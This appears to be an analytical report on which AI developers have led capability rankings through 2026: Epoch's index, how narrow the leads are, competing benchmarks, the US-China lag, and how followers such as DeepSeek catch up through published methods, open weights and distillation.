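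A revision that changes the gap between two models' scores by about one point can also move the base rate by ten percentage points. In the edition of the scores that Epoch AI used for its study of tenure, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Fable 5 had 161.00, so Anthropic did not take the record in June 2026. If that order had stood, OpenAI's share of all days would be 87% and persistence would be 69%.

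Same-day releases cause a similar difficulty. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the earlier edition, Opus 4.6 beats the previous record by 0.8 points and GPT-5.3 Codex beats it by 1.1, so the count puts OpenAI in the lead for four weeks and Anthropic for none. In the later edition, Opus 4.6 falls 0.1 points short of the previous record.

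The index also dates each model by its release rather than its first use. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were already using it to fix bugs. Mythos Preview has no general ECI score. The public record therefore shows OpenAI in the lead throughout that spring, but it is unclear whether OpenAI also led when the companies' unreleased models are counted.

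### How small the leads are

Fable 5 took the record with 162.5 points (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 points (159.0 to 164.9). The gap of 0.8 points equals about three weeks of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

Most changes at the top have been narrow. The 17 models that took the record between February 2024 and June 2026 beat the previous holder by a median of 2.0 points, or less than two months of progress. Only o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, had intervals entirely above that of the model they replaced. Checking for overlap is a crude test, because the scores share some of their errors, so two models may differ reliably even when their intervals overlap.

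Epoch AI treats any increase in the best score, however small, as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several spells in the lead would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Requiring a minimum margin reduces the number of times the lead passes between companies by more than this suggests. If a challenger had to beat the leading company's best score by one point, the nine changes of company up to June 2026 would fall to six. If it had to win by two points, the only changes left would be in November 2025, when Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, and three weeks later, when OpenAI overtook it.

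This record has mixed implications for a bargain. OpenAI has led on 80% of days, so it looks like a strong favourite, and it looks stronger still under a stricter rule. But its lead has mostly been narrow enough for a competitor to overtake it with one good release. A rival that publishes a new flagship model every two or three months can overcome a two-month lead.

A small gap in points can still matter a great deal on a particular task. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of hacking ability on a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks before it, failed every time, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. Lee puts the two models only four points apart on the general index. (The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were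 watching the network.)

### A second ranking disagrees

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for people choosing between them, publishes its own Intelligence Index. The index focuses on work people currently use AI for, and it often ranks the leading models in a different order.

OpenAI regained the lead on the ECI on 3 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the record, but it stayed clearly behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points that day, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

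Artificial Analysis (2026) brought out a new version of the index on 27 October. It replaced several benchmarks and based 60% of the total on private questions or answers. The companies then exchanged the lead quickly:

| Date in 2026 | In front | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57; GPT-6.1 Sol, 55; Gemini 4 Argon, 50 |
| By 9 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58; GPT-6 Astra, 57; Meta's Muse Wonder, 50 |
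| After 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship that autumn, was eight points behind the leader. Its successor, Carbon, took a one-point lead within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google offered Carbon first to organisations that defend computer networks, so it led before most customers could use it. Fable 5.2 then overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

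Even that larger lead depends on how long the model is set to reason. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62, so customers have to pay for the maximum setting to get the higher score.

When Artificial Analysis changed the tests for the new version of its index, Fable 5.1 went from five points ahead of Astra to eight points behind, with 49 points to Astra's 57. Both models were still on the market under the same names. Anyone counting changes of leader on this index would have to decide whether to include this reversal.

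Both indexes place Anthropic and OpenAI close together near the top in the autumn of 2026, and both show Anthropic taking the lead when it released Fable 5.2. But the second index casts doubt on OpenAI's long dominance, some of which may reflect the benchmarks that Epoch AI collects.

### Coding, mathematics and hacking

A single score can also hide that different companies lead in different skills. Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software, scaled to match its general index. A model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to do.

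Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless called the model state of the art in software engineering and other fields. Fable 5.1 also led on Artificial Analysis' coding test, with 70 points to Astra's 67, but each model ran inside its own company's coding tool, so the tools may account for part of the difference.

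Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that most generations of Claude had been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores implied, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. The two tendencies partly cancel out in the general ECI. A company that cared mainly about software might therefore conclude that Anthropic had led on more than the 17% of days in the first count.

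The gap was wider in hacking for a time. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend. Anthropic therefore led OpenAI in hacking by about four or five months in the same spring that OpenAI held the general record.

OpenAI has since caught up in at least some respects. It claims a score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and its more specialised GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS. The UK institute's December result is the most recent independent evidence, but it covers only OpenAI's models, so it cannot show which company leads.

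In early November Anthropic had the best scores in software engineering and scientific research, and Google had the best score in business workflows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* listed these scores, which predate GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
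| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Which of these matters most depends on where the gains from advanced AI come from, and the laboratories may disagree about that. Two companies could each believe they are ahead, one because of its mathematics and the other because of its software, and both could be right. Each would then ask for the larger share of the gains. None of the leaders is close to securing those gains yet. Hong's team gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

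### Challengers that have never led

Only three companies have held the ECI record since GPT-4. OpenAI held it first, Anthropic first took it in February 2024, and Google first took it in March 2025.

xAI came closest. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 146.9 when the record was 147.5, well within the margin of error. In the data behind its tenure study, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. It labels both figures as speculative. GPT-5 came out 29 days after Grok 4 and scored 3.1 points more. If the estimates are even roughly right, xAI spent far more computing power than OpenAI and still did not get in front.

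xAI has not been as close to the record since. Grok 4.20 was 4.1 points behind it in February 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta was 9.4 behind in April, and Grok 4.6 was 6.3 behind in August. The August gap equals a little over five months of progress at the usual rate.

Meta's position has swung more widely. Llama 2 was almost 13 points behind GPT-4 in July 2023. A year later, Llama 3.1 was within about one point of the record. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 12 points behind when it came out in April 2025. Muse Spark closed about half of that gap a year later, and Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points behind in August 2026.

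Meta and xAI are each still competitive on some measures. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same as Astra on Artificial Analysis' coding test in September. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder both did better than Gemini 4 Carbon at knowledge work, even though Carbon led the overall index.

Google's return is a reason not to rule out xAI or Meta. In August 2026 Google's best model on the ECI was more than five points behind the record, only about one point closer than xAI's, yet less than three months later Google led the other index. Meta's fall after Llama 3.1, however, shows that a laboratory can come close to the lead without later taking it. Over three and a half years, the only challengers to take the lead were Anthropic and Google, so a realistic forecast for the next year would give those two most of the probability not assigned to OpenAI. The nearest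 competitor to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may no longer be American. By August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (157.3) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) had both scored higher on the ECI than any model from xAI or Meta.

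## How far Chinese developers trail American ones

American companies have taken the ECI record from one another ten times since 2023, but no Chinese company has ever held it. Here, the leading country is the one whose developers have released the highest-scoring model. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

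To get these figures, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher. The time since then is the gap. On 27 January 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became the best Chinese model, with 148.2 points. American models had passed that level on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, so the gap was 5.7 months. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

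The index starts in January 2023, so the calculation uses no earlier data. Until a Chinese model matched GPT-4, the calculated gap could be no longer than the time since GPT-4's release. The average may therefore understate how far behind Chinese developers were in 2023.

Unlike Epoch AI, Stanford HAI found in its *AI Index* that American and Chinese models have traded the lead since early 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). Epoch AI used benchmark results, while Stanford HAI used votes by visitors to Arena.

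Even on Arena, the evidence for a shared lead is thin. An American model led on both dates that Caixin Global gives. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, or about 6 points, so voters would have preferred o1 about 51% of the time (own arithmetic). By March 2026 the American lead had grown to 39 points. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, noted in summer 2026 that Chinese models had reached Arena's overall top five but none had taken first place and held it. A Chinese model may still have led briefly, or on one of Arena's specialised rankings.

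The ECI's coverage is incomplete too. The scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September include no ByteDance model, although Arena's top Chinese model in March 2026 came from ByteDance. If ByteDance was ahead of its Chinese rivals that spring, the true lag was shorter than the index indicates.

### The sawtooth

The table below extends the series to September 2026. It lists the Chinese releases that shortened the lag, with Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen 3.8 Max for comparison. (The lags, averages and gaps in points are own arithmetic from Epoch AI's September scores unless a source is named. Unlike Epoch AI's own calculation, they do not treat scores within a point as equal.)

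| Chinese release | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag on release, months | Lag just before the next cut, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 | 13.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 19 Sep 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 26 Dec 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 25 Jul 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
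| Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | no cut |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3, 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.9 by 1 Sep |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 Aug 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.9 | no cut |

The lag in months drops when a Chinese developer releases a model good enough to pass another American milestone, then grows by a day every day until the next such release. An American release widens the gap in points immediately but doesn't change the lag in months on the day it comes out. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the record on the day it came out. By 3 September, after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was almost 9 points behind.

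The first large drop in the lag shows that measuring it in months can mislead when the frontier is moving slowly. Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. In the later scores, DeepSeek-V2, released that month, is 1.6 points below GPT-4. The first Chinese model clearly above GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September. By those scores, the lag fell from 18 months to three in a single day. The American record had risen by less than four points in the 15 months after GPT-4, so a similar gain by Alibaba covered more than a year of American progress.

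DeepSeek-R1 trailed by the shortest time. American models had first passed its level only 34 days earlier, when OpenAI released o1. That gap is well below Epoch AI's published minimum of four months. The four-month figure would fit a comparison with o1-mini and o1-preview, which were released 130 days before R1, but the September scores put both models below R1. R1 was still three points short of o1, the leading model at the time, and no Chinese model matched o1 until Qwen3 Thinking, more than seven months after o1's release. The 34-day gap therefore understates how long Chinese developers took to catch up with o1.

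Kimi K2 Thinking set a Chinese record in November 2025 but did not shorten the lag, because it ranked between the same two American models as its predecessor. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. How it compared with American models varied greatly by skill. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics contest, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, against GPT-5's 73.5%. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56.2%, against 66.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was already more than five months old.

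### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 unsettled American opinion about the race more than any other Chinese release since at least R1. It scored 157.3 on the ECI, between GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which followed on 5 March. That makes the lag 4.4 months. The 90% interval for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of 2.8 to 7.1 months if the American scores are held fixed.

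K3 did better in Moonshot's own results. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only a week earlier, so beating it on a narrow majority was impressive, though Moonshot had chosen the tests.

Arena's voters liked K3 even more, preferring its front-end code (the part of a website that users see) to that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* led with this result and said that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". He credited K3 and a new model from Alibaba, which, as the article disclosed, owns his newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.

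The ECI does not support either description. K3 cut the lag from 7.1 months to 4.4, but even at the favourable end of its interval it is about 12 weeks behind. Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that could regain some of their lead, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3. Axios's stronger argument was that a slightly weaker model that customers can run themselves for less money may win business even if it never leads, which would reduce the profits the American companies expect from being ahead.

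A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. In one exercise, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

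The gap was wider in a test of exploit development, where a model must turn a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. The institutes called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. The simulated network had no defenders, and the American models had their safeguards switched off. Customers get less help with hacking from the American models than these figures imply, so K3's disadvantage for an attacker may be smaller in practice.

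K3 entered Artificial Analysis' index in third place in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it had fallen to ninth, as newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI overtook it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Rank doesn't measure how far K3 trails other models, and it exaggerates the change because one company can push K3 down three places by releasing three better models.

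### Claims of parity

K3 was one of several Chinese models that observers described as level with the best American ones. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match models such as Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores nearly six points below Opus 4.8 and is 6.9 months behind the first American model at its level. It did better in hacking, where CAISI found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before.

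GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Interconnects asked in *GLM-5.3* (2026) how such a small model could match the leading public American ones. But by November, an Epoch AI report had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, quoted Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He said China was two to three months behind, and that the gap had been two to three years until DeepSeek's breakthrough. The ECI does not support the earlier figure. The longest lag in the table is 18 months, and the lag had fallen to about four months just before R1's release. His current estimate is more plausible for the lag when a new Chinese model comes out than for the average lag.

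Americans also disagree about the size of the lead, and many of them have a policy to defend. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counts. 80,000 Hours itself gives a similar estimate of about six and a half months but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the United States has more room to slow down than people assume.

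In June Elon Musk made a testable prediction that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, and Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so a Chinese model would match it in early January 2027 if the lag equals Epoch AI's average of seven months. On the ECI, K3 was five points below Fable 5 in the summer, and Qwen 3.8 Max was six points below.

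### Is the lag shrinking, steady or widening?

Besides the ECI and Arena, three series cover both countries. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a set of benchmarks. Its figures appear in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. NDTV reported the UK institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. Tom's Hardware gives scores from late November for Artificial Analysis' index. Arena's early figures come from Fortune (2026).

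| Yardstick | Earlier American lead | Later American lead | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, since GPT-4 | over 300 points (May 2023) | 39 points (March 2026) | shrinking |
| Arena, since R1 | about 6 points (February 2025) | 39 points (March 2026) | widening |
| LiveBench | 15% (early 2026), 9% (May), 6% (June) | 3% (September 2026) | shrinking |
| UK AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | shrinking |
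| ECI, by year | average 4.9 months (2025) | average 6.3 months (January–August 2026) | slightly wider |
| ECI, within 2026 | average 7.4 months (to 6 April) | average 5.6 months (7 April–August) | shrinking |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 in third place (July 2026) | 18 points (late November 2026) | widening |

LiveBench provides the most striking evidence that the lag is shrinking. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. LiveBench scores have a real zero, so the percentage gap between two models means more than it does on Arena, but it still tends to shrink as a test becomes easier for everyone. As an illustration, suppose the leader's odds of answering correctly are always twice the follower's. When the leader scores 60%, the follower scores 43%, which is 29% lower. When the leader scores 90%, the follower scores 82%, which is only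 9% lower.

This effect cannot explain the whole fall on LiveBench. In September the American odds of a correct answer were only about 1.17 times DeepSeek's, and odds that close could not produce a 15% gap, however hard the questions were (own arithmetic). Chinese developers really did catch up on these tasks. Still, Bloomberg Intelligence ranked V4.1 Flash sixth, and only three of LiveBench's 15 ranked models were Chinese.

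The UK institute's estimate is harder to dismiss, because Chinese models have usually been weak at hacking. More frequent releases could also shrink the lag. In 2025 Chinese developers went about six months between releases that shortened the lag on the ECI. In 2026 they have gone only one to two months, which gives the lag less time to grow back. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have each made at least one of the 2026 releases. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of developers making competitive models, so a failure by one or two of them would not take the country out of the race.

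The main evidence for a steady lag is the longer record. The lag has averaged about five and a half months since R1. The average rose between 2025 and 2026, even if scores within a point count as equal, but largely because R1 had made the lag unusually small in early 2025, and the lag has fallen since April. Hindustan Times says Chinese developers have been around six months behind "for some time". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months, plus two more for models that American laboratories have built but not released.

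These estimates confirm each other less than they appear to. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's average, and 80,000 Hours describes a very similar calculation across dozens of tests, so the several writers who repeat roughly six months may be relying on one measurement. In September, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published a somewhat different estimate that put open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

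The most recent evidence suggests that the gap is widening. In late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between them. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach up to nine months, because the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad and American laboratories have made distillation harder. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips.

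Some of the 18-point gap comes from changes Artificial Analysis made to its benchmarks in October. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did worse on some of the additions, including a test of how often a model invents facts. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of only 11 to 12 points on the same index, which would fit a comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and Gemini 4 Carbon (59), the leaders before Fable 5.2 came out. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model on a separate ranking, the Progress Index.

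On the ECI, American models passed K3's level on 5 March, so the Chinese lag on 4 December was at most nine months. It would have been nine months if no later Chinese model had beaten K3, and shorter if one had beaten GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6 points. The safest reading is that the lag held at around five to seven months until September, with faster progress on some tests, and that it may have begun to widen since.

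### How close the lead has come to changing hands

These estimates all put the United States ahead, though they differ on the size of its lead. Zhang's estimate is two to three months, Sacks's is six to nine, and the forecasts in Tom's Hardware are nine.

Chinese models came closest to the ECI record in July 2025, when Alibaba's newly released Qwen3 Thinking trailed it by 2.7 points. The gap widened 13 days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Qwen3 Thinking's uncertainty interval overlapped with that of o3-pro, the leader at the time, so the two may have been level during those 13 days. A year later, K3's interval barely touched Fable 5's.

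To take the record, a Chinese release has to improve on its Chinese predecessor by more points than that predecessor trails the record. Qwen3 Thinking came closest, gaining 2.8 points when it needed 5.5. R1 gained 6.6 but needed 9.6, and K3 gained 3.8 but needed 8.9. After Astra, the next Chinese release needed almost 9 points, more than any Chinese developer had gained in a single release since the start of 2024. Several smaller gains could also close the gap, but only if American developers released little in the meantime.

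Among American laboratories, a two-month lead often disappears when a rival releases its next model. Chinese developers' lag behind American ones, however, has shortened eight times since DeepSeek-V2 and has never fallen to zero. Three and a half years without a change of leader do not rule one out, but they mean that the size of the American lead is much less certain than its existence, at least for released models.

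Uncertainty about whether China is four months behind or nine adds little to the insurance value of a bargain between the two governments. The size of the lag matters more for the benefit of making the race safer. With a lead of only four months, the United States could be under pressure to take risks that it would avoid with a lead of several years, even if both governments expected the United States to win.

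## How followers catch up, and whether they can overtake

Since early 2025, Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about half a year on average. The leader here is again the developer with the best released model. A follower can gain on the leader by using its published methods, building on open-weight models, training on its models' answers or hiring its staff. The falling cost of reaching a given level of capability also helps. These advantages can explain a short lag, but a follower needs something more to take the lead.

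### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 are an unusually well-documented case of a follower catching up, because the company published its methods and training costs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 671-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips.

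Several techniques kept the cost down. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about one in 18 of its parameters for each token. It also saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text it has processed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and it scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

The final training of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its test runs on architectures, algorithms and data, and the figure does not measure what it spent on staff or on buying chips. The figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the training when you already know exactly what to do. Finding out what to do costs more, and a follower can avoid part of that expense.

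*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company then taught V3's base model to reason at length before answering. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and for mathematics and programming a simple program checked them. Each answer then received a score relative to its group:

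A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (own arithmetic). This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second neural network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves compute. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest.

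Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 at the same rental price, so the two models together cost $5.87 million (own arithmetic). The total again leaves out preliminary work, including experiments with a smaller model on different chips.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1:

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
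| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was clearly behind on science, code editing and factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The mixed results are consistent with the ECI, where R1 scored three points below o1.

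### Published methods, open weights and staff

DeepSeek built on American research. V3 is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and GRPO modifies PPO, which OpenAI researchers published the same year. OpenAI did not publish the recipe for o1, but competitors could see from its release that training a model to reason at length was worth the money. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, notes that DeepSeek also recorded two approaches that had failed early in its work on R1, which is useful information for competitors. Such disclosures plausibly save a follower months, but the case of R1 does not show how many.

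Open weights save a follower more work, because it does not have to train a base model. DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models this way from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Anyone with enough hardware can start from the best open model, so they need be no further behind the leaders than that model is. But the hardware is an obstacle, since a model can be as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

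Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average from 2023 to October 2025. The average lag since January 2026 has been slightly longer, at four months.

Open models' lag in hacking has fallen to between four and seven months, depending on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a long attack on a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.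 Open models may take longer to match those jumps.

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including what did not work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 on the ECI. In China, Luo Fuli, whom DeepSeek lists as a former member of the R1 team, joined the group behind Xiaomi's MiMo models. Gul reports that within 12 months of the first MiMo release, the series accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens that customers processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Anthropic and Xiaomi also had money, chips and many other researchers, so neither case shows how much the people who moved contributed.

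### The falling cost of a given capability

Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, over six times as many, yet V3 scored about seven points higher on the ECI. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level must have fallen by a factor of at least 2.8 a year (own arithmetic).

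Followers have recently done better than that rate would predict. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about one-eleventh of the compute. At a rate of 2.8 a year, the compute required would have fallen by a factor of only 1.6 in that time, leaving a factor of about seven unexplained. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and 2.8 is a minimum, so the unexplained factor may be much smaller. Better methods, tuning to benchmarks, or training on American models' answers could account for some of it.

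More efficient training methods also help the leader. If a laboratory with ten times a follower's compute adopts the same method, it can use the compute it saves to train a better model. The method therefore narrows the gap only if the leader does not adopt it or gains little from extra compute.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, to imitate answers collected from a stronger model, the teacher. This gives the student worked solutions that it might never have found by trial and error.

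DeepSeek measured how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's outputs. It trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1's help, and the model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. Neither matched R1, which solved 79.8%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests why the difference was so large. It compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model by the share of problems each solves at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning did not widen the range of problems the original model could sometimes solve, but distillation from R1 did, apparently because the model learned new patterns of reasoning from R1. The model was small, so the experiment does not settle what reinforcement learning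 can do in frontier models.

Distillation also needs little training data. DeepSeek's samples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, while V3's original training used roughly 3,400 times as many (own arithmetic). But the student model has to start from a good base model, which somebody has to pay to train.

### The accusations of 2026

American laboratories forbid competitors to distil their models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

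The White House made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

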